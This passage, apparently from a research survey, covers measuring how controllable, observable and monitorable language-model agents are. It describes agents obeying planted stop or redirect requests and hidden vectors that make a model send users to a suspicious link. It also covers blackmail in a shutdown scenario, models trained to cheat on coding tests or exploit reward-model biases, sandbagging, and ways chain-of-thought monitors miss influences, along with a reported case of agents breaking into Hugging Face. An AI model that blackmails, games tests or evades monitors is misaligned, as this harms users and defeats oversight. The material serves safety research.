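| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 16 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |

Without a signature check, the models that obeyed genuine requests most also tended to obey planted ones (rank correlation 0.74, from only seven models). Judged only by how often it obeyed genuine requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro looks like one of the most controllable models in the table, but anyone who could edit a file it was reading could usually stop it. Fable 5 looks disobedient in the middle column, but it almost always complied when it could verify the request, so its refusals look more like caution about unverified text than unwillingness to stop. The trade-off is not absolute, because DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well at both obeying genuine requests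 and rejecting planted ones without a check.

The two errors also differ in how much harm they do, and the harm depends on whether the signal is to stop or to redirect. Stopping for a stranger wastes some work, but an agent that lets a stranger redirect it may start working for that stranger. High obedience to redirect signals is therefore more dangerous than high obedience to stop signals, unless the agent can tell who sent them.

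Sometimes both senders have a legitimate claim to be obeyed. In another of Munirathinam's experiments, a server displayed a request for automated agents to leave. When the agent's operator had authorised the work, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, while GPT-4o-mini obeyed the server in all five. Whether GPT-4o-mini's result counts as success depends on whether the server's owner or the agent's operator should take priority.

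A controllability measure must therefore specify who gives the input, what the input is meant to achieve and a time limit. Car makers' controllability classes for drivers come close, because they concern timely reactions by the people involved to avoid a specified harm. The studies of language models use very different limits. Bhargava and colleagues allow ten tokens of prompt and look at the next token, while Cheng and colleagues allow five turns of conversation. Biyani and colleagues judge the agent's immediate response, plus one more response if the agent checks the signature, so their rates don't show whether a second request would have worked or whether the agent would have stayed stopped.

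The most useful limit for a stop signal is probably the number of actions the agent takes before it halts. In Munirathinam's runs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini issued about 2.5 more commands after the signal, which was harmless because the server check only read information. But even one more command is too many if it deletes a database. A harness can block that command, but a process that an earlier command started on another machine may keep running after the agent stops.

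## Observing the internal states of a language model

Tests of stopping and steering record what an agent does after a signal arrives. An earlier warning requires working out the agent's internal state, which is the problem of observability. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) believed they were the first to analyse observability formally for language models. They asked, partly in jest, whether models have "feelings", meaning internal histories that never show in the output, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that word.

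### When the text determines the state

Liu and colleagues give the model a window of c tokens. At each step a network φ turns the window x into a list of numbers y, and a rule π turns y into the next token u. The oldest token drops out, the others move up one place, and u goes in at the end:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + bu(t)

u(t) = π(y(t)), y(t) = φ(x(t))

The state is the context window. At each step, A shifts the tokens in the window and b puts the new token, u, in last place. The paper calls the activations the "mental state" and y the output, but a chatbot's user sees only u.

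At each step, the model adds the token it has just written to the end of its context window. Once it has written enough tokens to fill the window, the window contains only its output, so anyone who has read that output knows the whole state. For a window of 200,000 tokens, this takes 200,000 tokens of output. An observer who also knows the starting text knows the state from the beginning. Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary transformers are observable as long as no text is hidden.

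They also prove that observability can fail when a model feeds continuous vectors back to itself instead of tokens. As printed, this conflicts with the earlier result, which covers any deterministic rule π. The proof works only because its observer sees something coarser than the vector that the model feeds back. Observability therefore depends on whether the observer sees everything that re-enters the model. A developer who logs the vectors can reconstruct the state, but a user who sees only the nearest words may not be able to.

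### Two prompts that look the same

Most chatbots have a simpler source of hidden state, which is a system prompt that users can't read. Suppose a shop's chatbot has one of these two:

- Prompt A: "Answer customers politely."
- Prompt B: "Answer customers politely. If anyone asks for a refund, say the deadline has passed."

Suppose a chatbot runs under one of two hidden system prompts, A or B, which are identical except that B contains an extra sentence. When a customer asks when the shop opens, the chatbot replies "At nine" under either prompt. The visible text is the same, but the activations differ because of the extra sentence. Liu and colleagues call the internal histories that fit the visible text the indistinguishable set. The model is observable for a given user prompt only if this set has a single member, and here it has two. If the customer asks for a refund instead, the two prompts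 produce different replies, so the set has only one member.

An observer has to find an input that produces different outputs under the two prompts, as with the two copies of an agent that differed only in a memory file. If B responded to an unknown eight-digit code instead of the word "refund", a tester would need about 50 million attempts on average to find the code.

Liu and colleagues measured the size of the indistinguishable set in two older models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, which always chose their most probable token. They varied something hidden, gave the model an ordinary sentence and let it write up to 100 tokens. The table shows the largest group of hidden settings that produced identical text, as an approximate share of all the settings they tried:

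| What was hidden | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One token before the user's text | 35% | 20% |
| A vector averaged from ten random tokens | 70% | 15% |
| The size of a one-step memory | 80% | 30% |

Improving the prompt helped more than waiting longer. Optimising a very short user prompt to make GPT-2's text depend on the hidden token reduced the largest group to about 1% of the settings. The same prompt also worked well when the hidden item was a vector, but not when it was a memory setting, so a prompt that reveals one kind of hidden state may not reveal another.

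These percentages don't measure danger, because many of the indistinguishable states were probably harmless. A stray word before a sentence often makes no difference to what the model does later. The dangerous pairs are those whose outputs match at first and differ later, and Liu and colleagues showed that these are easy to make. They optimised a hidden vector so that the text stayed normal for a set number of tokens and then changed. When a user asked whether language models are dangerous, LLaMA-2-7B began with the same sentence under the harmless and the malicious vector, but under the malicious one it then sent the user to a suspicious link. Finding such a vector took less than ten minutes on consumer graphics cards and left the model's weights unchanged.

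### Access, completeness and interpretation

Customers see only text, and the shop that wrote the system prompt may rent the model from a developer who doesn't share its activations. The developer can see the text, the system prompt and the activations. Activations are calculated from the context and the weights, so a developer who has saved every token can also recompute them later, apart from small rounding differences.

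A full record of a model's activations may not capture the agent's whole state, because part of that state lies outside the model. Suppose an agent schedules a job to empty a folder at midnight and then ends its session. If nothing about the job enters the context of the next session, the activations in that session contain no trace of it. A memory file affects the activations only when the agent reads it, and another agent may hold an instruction it has not yet passed on. To capture the whole state, a developer also has to record files, running processes and messages.

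Even a perfect record of a model's internal states is hard to interpret. A model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per layer produces 300,000 numbers for each token, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the agent is about to deceive someone. Engineers rarely have this problem with a boiler, because they chose the state variables and know that x₁ is a temperature. Training determines what the numbers in a neural network represent, but it doesn't label them.

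### Probes and learned features

A probe is a small classifier that reads one concept from the activations. In its simplest form it calculates a score

s = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations at one layer. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and choose w and b so that the score separates them. A probe is cheap to run, but it measures only the concept that someone thought to label. It can also learn the wrong one. If all the dishonest examples concern money, the probe may simply detect talk about money.

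Nosrati and colleagues describe a method called LiSeCo that uses probes to steer a model. It sets a safe range for the score at each layer and, when an activation falls outside, moves it back by the smallest possible amount. For the rule w·h ≤ α, the correction is to subtract

((w·h − α) / |w|²) w

With w = (3, 4), h = (2, 1) and α = 5, the score is 10. Subtracting (0.6, 0.8) from h gives (1.4, 0.2), which has a score of 5, equal to α. The method provably keeps the score in range, but this makes the model safer only if the score measures the right thing. The survey lists the method's main limits as the need for labelled probes and representative training data.

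Researchers can also look for concepts without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Someone then has to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts in which it is most active.

The texts that most activate a feature can be misleading about what it represents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes a feature that was most active in passages about neutron capture, the Hubble constant and a conference in Tallinn. A new method in the paper linked the feature to the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the model appears to treat the passages as fabricated. When the researchers suppressed the feature in a safety test, the number of runs in which the model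 remarked that it was being tested fell from 28 to 10 out of 50. Someone who had labelled the feature "technical writing", as the passages naturally suggest, would not have predicted this drop.

### Reading the words a model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens, a new method, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. A small change δ in the activations at one layer changes those at the final layer by about Jδ, where J is a matrix of derivatives. This matrix varies with the text, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 texts. They multiply an activation by the averaged J and then apply the network's usual conversion from its final layer to word scores. This produces a ranked list of words and requires no labels or further training.

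One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens lists "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses "spider" or only produces it as a by-product, the researchers exchanged the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this type, the exchange produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

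Interventions also show how much of a probe's signal affects the answer. For each unspoken concept, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe from average activations and split it into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The first part accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. So most of what a probe picks up may have little influence on what the model does.

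The lens makes errors in both directions. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the list whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the answer when the model was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish, so the list contained a concept that played no part in that task.

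In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke lines in about the right places, so it was using the line length, yet the lens listed no numbers. When the model was asked for the length, the lens did list numbers, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. These experiments used only 8 and 11 passages, but the pattern was consistent.

The second error is more worrying for safety. The directions the lens can name account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it no longer shows up in the list, and that a plan may have no single-word name. They do not claim that monitoring these words is sufficient.

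### Readings from safety tests

In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and found out that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to artificial situations. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

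The model never resorted to blackmail in 180 runs of the unmodified test, which by the formula for driver tests supports a rate below about 1.7% at 95% confidence. The rate was 7% once the signs of recognition were gone, so the low rate in the unmodified test depended partly on the model treating the scenario as fictional. The 7% does not predict the rate in real use either, because the network would never normally run with 28 directions removed.

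The researchers also examined models that others had deliberately trained to misbehave, including one that had learned to cheat on programming tests. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" often appeared at the start of this model's responses, and almost never in a comparison model. However, the words had already appeared after the model was trained on documents describing such cheating, before it had practised any, so they may partly reflect what a model has read about rather than what it tends to do.

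In another model, trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, the lens listed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, but never in the comparison model. In both cases the researchers knew about the hidden behaviour, so they could choose which words to count. An auditor of a new model has to choose them without knowing what is wrong.

In an experiment closer to a real audit, an AI agent used the lens to judge 18 claims about what had happened inside Opus 4.6 in six transcripts. In four transcripts it scored about as well as an agent with a natural-language autoencoder, a more resource-intensive tool that describes activations in sentences. In a transcript where the model answered an English message in Russian, the agent with the lens scored 6.0 out of 10 and the agent with the autoencoder scored 9.9. One claim was that the model represented the user as Russian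 before the first cultural clue, the word "vodka". The lens showed no sign of this. But the answer key was based on the autoencoder's output, so the lens may have missed the representation, or the autoencoder may have described something that wasn't there.

### Building observability into the architecture

Developers could try to design a network that is observable instead of interpreting a finished one. Hamdan, Pan and Cetin (2024) did this in *Sparse Mamba* for the linear layers of the Mamba architecture, by putting the matrices in a standard form that always passes Kalman's test. With two state variables, A has the rows (0, −a₀) and (1, −a₁), and C is the row (0, 1). Then CA is (1, −a₁), which is never a multiple of C, so the matrix with rows C and CA has rank 2 whatever values training gives to a₀ and a₁.

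Hamdan and colleagues enforced controllability and observability in Mamba, and report 5% better perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and 3% less training time than the original. They also changed how the matrices are initialised, so these results don't isolate the effect of observability. Neither result concerns risk. An experiment on risk could, for example, test whether people can detect a hidden instruction more easily in the new model.

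There is also little reason to expect that they could. "Observable" here means that a layer's output determines its hidden state. The developer can already read that state directly, and a user sees neither the state nor the output, because many further layers and a choice of token lie between the output and the text. Observability does not reveal what the state means, and an observable layer can still be unstable. For example, when a₀ = 2 and a₁ = −3, the eigenvalues are 1 and 2.

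The test also assumes fixed matrices. As *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) explains, Mamba's matrices and its time step Δ change with each token, and a test on fixed matrices can then be wrong in either direction:

- In Mamba2, a later version, A is a single number times the identity matrix. With C fixed, the rank would be 1 for any number of state variables, as in Perrier's example of a single toxicity score. But C changes with each token, and n sufficiently different versions of C can reveal all n variables.
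- With a₀ = 1 and a₁ = 0, the standard form passes the test. But Mamba multiplies its state at each step by exp(ΔA), and if the tokens happen to make Δ equal to π every time, this is −1 times the identity. The outputs then show only the second variable, with alternating sign, and never the first.

### When an internal reading could measure risk

A risk metric needs a procedure that others can repeat, and internal readings can provide one. Gurnee and colleagues define an evaluation-awareness score as the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words. Anyone with access to the model and the averaged matrices can calculate the score.

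Its error rate is a bigger problem. The researchers applied the score to transcripts of Opus 4.6 in which the natural-language autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. A randomly chosen flagged position scored higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one 85.3% of the time, but flagged positions are rare. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the flagged positions would also catch about 26% of the rest, giving 158 correct alarms and about 24,400 false ones. An alarm at any one position would therefore be weak evidence of test awareness, though the score could help reviewers decide which transcripts to read first.

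The 85.3% also measures agreement between two interpretability tools rather than accuracy, since nobody has an independent record of when the model was aware of a test. Errors the tools share would inflate the score.

A metric must also work on unfamiliar data. When researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the score meant to detect whether the model recognised a test fell in all 11 sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant in eight. Comparisons with real use were less clear. Of 16 sets of tests, 12 had a higher average score than Anthropic's internal coding sessions, but only 10 had a higher average than its internal chat conversations. In the six that didn't score higher than the chats, either the model didn't recognise the test or the score failed to detect that it had.

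Scores may not be comparable between models either. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens tended to show the concept more often in larger models. A larger model could therefore show more alarming words only because the lens works better on it, so each model would need its own baseline.

Interventions provide some evidence for the link to harm, since the blackmail experiment shows that words in the list can affect whether a model misbehaves. But none of the experiments with the lens compared readings with harm that agents later caused, so they don't show predictive validity.

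Training can change the readings as well. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupts a task and asks it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions, using two dishonesty scores that run from 0 to 1. On both tests, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the lens. The researchers also removed the directions for these words from both versions of the model:

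| Test | Original model | After training | Original, words removed | After training, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Removing the words eliminated most of the improvement on the first test. On the second, the trained model was still better by 0.25, compared with 0.33 before, so about three quarters of the improvement did not depend on those words. A metric that counted them would have improved on both tests without showing this difference. The experiment does not show what happens if a developer trains a model directly on such a metric. That training might change the words without changing the behaviour.

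Finally, an internal reading must add information that the text doesn't provide. In 71% of unmodified runs of the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, so a reader could have noticed this without access to the model's activations. The lens is worth the extra work if it detects recognition among the other 29% of runs without raising false alarms in runs where the model did not recognize the test.

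## Scoring how well written reasoning reveals behaviour

Most advanced models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model, the monitor, can read this text and raise an alarm without access to activations. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a score for how well such monitoring works. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict chosen properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is cheating.

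A monitor can follow a chain of thought that leaves out some of the model's computation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long multiplication that omits "2 × 2 = 4", a step the monitor can fill in. Monitoring fails when the text lacks the relevant information or when the monitor can't interpret what is there, and a low score doesn't show which of these happened.

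### Three kinds of test

OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change the input, for example by adding a hint that points to one answer. The monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the change influenced the model.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
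- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that researchers can check independently, such as cheating on a coding task. The monitor has to predict it from the reasoning or actions.

Outcome-property tests are the closest to real harm, but they need a model that misbehaves. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports no result on the only open-source dataset of this kind, because the model never misbehaved on it. OpenAI expects better-aligned models to make this problem more common. Intervention tests avoid it because they can use harmless influences, such as hints, but nobody can tell whether a hint changed the outcome of any particular run.

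### Building the score

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question in 20% of runs, and in 60% of runs when the prompt contains a hint that the answer is B. Call these rates p₀ and p₁. The share of B answers attributable to the hint is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3

Of 100 runs with the hint, 60 end in B. The model would have given about 20 of those answers without the hint, and the other 40 or so are extra. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that epidemiologists call R the excess fraction.

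The monitor now reads the reasoning from those 60 runs and flags 30 of them as influenced by the hint. Its raw hit rate, h, is 0.5. This may be unfair to the monitor, because the hint may have made no difference in some of the other 30. The score therefore divides h by R, with a maximum of 1:

adjusted hit rate = min(1, h/R) = 0.5 / (2/3) = 0.75

The last step penalises false alarms. The true-negative rate is the share of runs without the target behaviour or influence that the monitor leaves unflagged. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the full score uses the geometric mean of two such rates, one for runs with the hint where the final answer differed from the hinted one, and one for runs without the hint. If both rates are 0.9, the score is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

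*CoT monitorability* (2026) explains why OpenAI multiplies these rates instead of using F1, a common measure that combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 depends on how often the model misbehaves. For a monitor that catches 75% of bad runs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, F1 is 0.81 when half the runs are bad and 0.13 when 1% are. The product is 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 in both cases, so it allows fairer comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates. The actual rate still matters to an operator, though. If 100 runs in 10,000 are bad, this monitor raises 75 correct alarms and 990 false ones.

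### A target that nobody can observe

Fu and colleagues show that the 0.75 is only an upper bound on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor detected. An answer counts as caused by the hint if the model would not have given it without the hint. This is a counterfactual question, because each run happens either with or without the hint.

In the example, suppose exactly 40 of the 60 B answers were caused by the hint. If all 30 flags fell on those 40, the monitor caught 75% of them. But 20 flags might have fallen on the answers that the model would have given anyway, leaving only 10 for the other 40, or 25%. In general, the true rate lies between

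max(0, (h + R − 1)/R) and min(1, h/R)

The hint may also have led the model away from answer B in some runs. In that case it caused more than 40 of the 60, but the true rate still lies between these bounds. More runs estimate the bounds more precisely but do not close the gap between them. The gap disappears when the model never gives the target answer without the hint.

Fu and colleagues propose reporting a second score that uses the lower bound. They also mention an OpenAI research note of 20 October 2026 that derives equivalent bounds. The second score matters most when a hint is weak, as a monitor that flags runs at random can show:

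| Hint and monitor | Original score | Score with lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hint raises B from 20% to 60%; monitor from the worked example | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| Same hint; monitor flags half of all runs at random | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Hint raises B from 20% to 25%; monitor flags a fifth of all runs at random | 0.800 | 0 |

In the last row, only a fifth of the B answers are due to the hint, so a monitor that flags a fifth of them gets a perfect adjusted hit rate, even if it reads nothing. It then scores higher than the monitor in the worked example.

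The choice of bound can also change conclusions about training. Fu and colleagues trained three models to describe in their reasoning how an inserted cue affected them. With three training methods and three monitors, this gave 27 comparisons with the untrained models. Their scores leave out the true-negative rate for runs without the cue, which hardly varied. The original score rose in all 27 comparisons and the lower-bound score in 26. On one set of logic questions, however, the original score for Qwen3.5-4B rose by 12 points out of 100 while the lower-bound score fell by 6.

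A stricter check compares the lower-bound score after training with the original score before it. If the lower bound is higher, the product of the true detection rate and the true-negative rate must have risen, apart from sampling error. The published averages meet this condition in 14 of the 27 comparisons.

Bürger and colleagues interpret the same formula differently. They want the reasoning to mention every key influence, including any hint the model relied on, even if it would have reached the same answer without it. If the model relied on the hint in all 60 runs, a monitor that flagged 30 caught half the cases, and 0.75 is again too high.

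They also leave out the true-negative rate, because a model that answers C after a hint for B may still have been influenced by the hint. A flag on that run would count as a false alarm even if it was correct. They acknowledge that, without this rate, a model that called every fact in its prompt influential would get a perfect score.

### Hints that only seem to work

The formula is valid only when the hint actually raises the rate of the target answer. OpenAI's evaluations run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. A hint that has no effect will still appear to raise that rate almost half the time, by chance. The original method kept every question with a positive estimated effect, so its average could include many questions where the hint had no effect.

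This produced a false warning during one of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning runs. On a test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly, the score appeared to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues found that by then the model was mostly making ordinary mistakes, so there was little sandbagging for a monitor to find.

OpenAI's new method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether a question qualifies and the rest to calculate its score. A question qualifies only if its estimated effect exceeds 1.96 times the standard error. OpenAI doesn't report a score if fewer than 10% of questions qualify, so the sandbagging test has no reportable score from about training step 600 onwards.

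The filter also removes many real but moderate influences. With 18 runs per condition in the qualifying stage, a hint that raised an answer's frequency from 20% to 40% would usually fail the filter. The score therefore mainly measures how well a monitor detects strong influences.

### Reasoning length, training and model size

OpenAI tested several of its own models, including o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, and three from other developers: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. It found most of them "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final answers.

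Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Length is not the only factor, because DiffusionGemma is about as monitorable as the comparable Gemma model despite writing shorter chains of thought. OpenAI also trained a family of models using amounts of compute that varied by a factor of about 100. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one's capability and be easier to monitor, but it used more computation per answer. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

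Reinforcement learning could make reasoning less informative, for example by rewarding shorter text. OpenAI saw no material decline over two large training runs, and some improvement in the early steps. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found the same early improvement in two small models, but its size depended on the training data. Their scores run from 0 to 1, and the table averages the gains over both models:

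| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The difference between the two periods is probably somewhat exaggerated. The early gain is measured up to the best score in the first 300 steps, and the later gain is measured from that same score, so a lucky fluctuation raises the early gain and lowers the later one.

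Xiong and colleagues found only a weak and inconsistent link between monitorability and capability. In Qwen3-4B, for instance, the correlation was negative for maths and positive for code. This suggests that monitorability could pass the fourth test of a risk metric, which requires information beyond general capability. However, the evidence comes from training checkpoints of just two models.

Newer models may not keep the levels of monitorability that OpenAI found in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

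An architecture that does more computation before writing each word might make a model less monitorable. Looped models do this by passing the text through the same layers several times. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, note speculation that Astra is built this way. They found no evidence that looped models are systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. However, the only looped models with strong reasoning they could test were small, and they ran each question only four times per condition. With so few runs, a hint that had no effect on an answer the model gives half the time would still appear to work 36% of the time.

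### Agreement between tasks and between monitors

If monitorability were a general trait of a model, its scores on different tasks should rise and fall together. Xiong and colleagues found strong correlations between scores on science, code and general questions as training progressed, and weaker ones with maths. These were all intervention tests, so the result doesn't show whether the three kinds of test agree. In OpenAI's suite, one test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) gave very low scores even though models did well on most others. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that the link between monitorability and a model's ability to control its own reasoning also varies with the test.

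The score also depends heavily on the monitor. OpenAI found that larger models were generally better monitors, and that giving a monitor more time to reason helped most when it could see the chain of thought. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the same reasoning by Qwen3.5-4B scored 60, 69 or 76 out of 100, depending on which of three models monitored it. Two of the monitors scored it higher than the reasoning of the larger Qwen3.5-9B, and the third scored it very slightly lower.

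*OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine monitors on about 16,000 chains of thought. Average scores ranged from 11 to 70. A model built to filter unsafe content scored lowest, but scores also varied widely among the four general-purpose models, from 39 to 68. The best monitor was a small model that Yan and colleagues had trained for this task, so a monitor's size doesn't reliably predict its score.

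The wording of the monitor's task mattered too. Grok 4.6 scored 76 when asked about a specific form of sycophancy, such as whether an authority's opinion had moved the model towards answer B, but 35 when asked about sycophancy in general. An operator who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect is closer to the general case.

### Influences that shape the reasoning but never appear in it

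A common explanation for poor monitorability is that the model's answer is fixed before it starts reasoning, and the reasoning only justifies it. If so, monitoring should work on tasks the model can't do without reasoning. Bürger and colleagues tested this with medical cases in which Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses. They kept only cases that the model diagnosed correctly less than 1% of the time without reasoning.

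They then removed one fact at a time and measured how much less often the model answered correctly. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers in the cases that qualified, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either fact as a reason, so both scores were close to zero. Each estimate used at least 1,000 runs per condition, far more than in most studies of this kind.

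To test whether the fact influenced the answer directly rather than through the reasoning, the researchers took reasoning written without the fact, added the fact to the prompt and made the model answer at the point where it had first settled on a diagnosis. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have come from changes to the reasoning, even though the text did not mention the fact.

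The tasks were harmless, and the largest model tested had 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when the monitored behaviour requires many consecutive steps. Planning a complicated attack might require them, but a bias that slightly shifts each step would not.

### The score as a stand-in for observability

Unlike Kalman's test for observability, a monitorability score depends on the monitor and what it is looking for. A high score from one monitor is evidence that the text contains useful information, but a low score doesn't prove that it contains none, just as a failed search for a prompt doesn't prove that no such prompt exists.

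The score also covers much less than the agent's full state. An agent with a dormant instruction in its memory file need not mention that instruction while doing other work, so the agent could score well on every test and still give no warning. OpenAI tried to draw out what models had left unwritten by asking them follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". The new reasoning gave monitors more information than the models' replies alone.

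The score also depends on how much of its reasoning the model writes down, which training can change without making the model's actions safer. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, Qwen3.5-9B had to choose the main selling point for a privacy app that secretly collected its users' data. It chose privacy both before and after training, but the trained versions also wrote that they chose it to get more downloads. One monitor's positive judgements rose from none in four to four in four. Customers would be misled either way, but an operator would have a better chance of stopping it after training. OpenAI tries to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought itself so that it stays informative.

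The AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposes that companies also report how much reasoning their architectures allow outside the written text. One measure is opaque serial depth, roughly the longest sequence of computation a model can perform without writing anything readable. It would show how much reasoning a model could leave out of its text, while the monitorability score estimates how much a monitor detects in particular tests.

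The best evidence that written reasoning can warn of real harm comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yan and colleagues cite OpenAI's later conclusion that a chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This supports the use of monitors, but one incident examined in hindsight cannot establish that the score predicts harm.

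## Consistency and robustness measured in fifteen language-model agents

A monitor's warning covers a single run, but the same agent may act differently when a customer repeats or rewords a request. In 2026, researchers measured such differences in 15 agents, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* contains the scores from the final version of their study. The researchers divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure robustness by comparing an agent's accuracy with and without a disturbance, whereas the race-car study measured it as a distance to breaking a rule.

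Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The Princeton researchers argue that this definition does not yet apply to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or which tasks and conditions an agent will face. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adopts the same four groups and adds two that the Princeton scores do not cover. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and governability is whether they can audit and constrain decisions over time.

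### The tests

The agents run on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They worked on two benchmarks:

- GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning.
- τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. An agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26.

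Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where possible. Results still vary at that setting, partly because server load affects how the hardware rounds numbers. Reasoning models do not let users change the temperature, so they ran at their default settings, which may have lowered their consistency scores.

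For the robustness tests, the researchers changed one thing at a time:

- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- A program made tool calls fail, with a probability of 20% per call. The faults included timeouts, server errors and incomplete data.
- Another program changed the format of tools and data, for example from "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or from 14:00 to 2:00 PM.

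Paraphrases do not always preserve a task's difficulty. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but its paraphrase asks directly about Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. The only automatic filters the researchers describe are for formatting and length, and these would not catch the change in difficulty.

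The fault test is also milder than its nominal 20% fault rate. According to the published outline of the code, the program retries a failed call up to three times before reporting the failure to the agent, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.105. If the code runs as printed, a fault reaches the agent in only about 2.1% of calls (20% of 0.105). An agent that makes 20 calls would see no fault in about 65% of runs.

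In an earlier version of the study, agents could find GAIA's answers in an input file or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. Princeton University reports that the team closed these routes for the final version. Such leaks can raise measured reliability as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up the answer tends to give the same one every time, however the question is worded.

### Twelve metrics in four groups

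Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same order |
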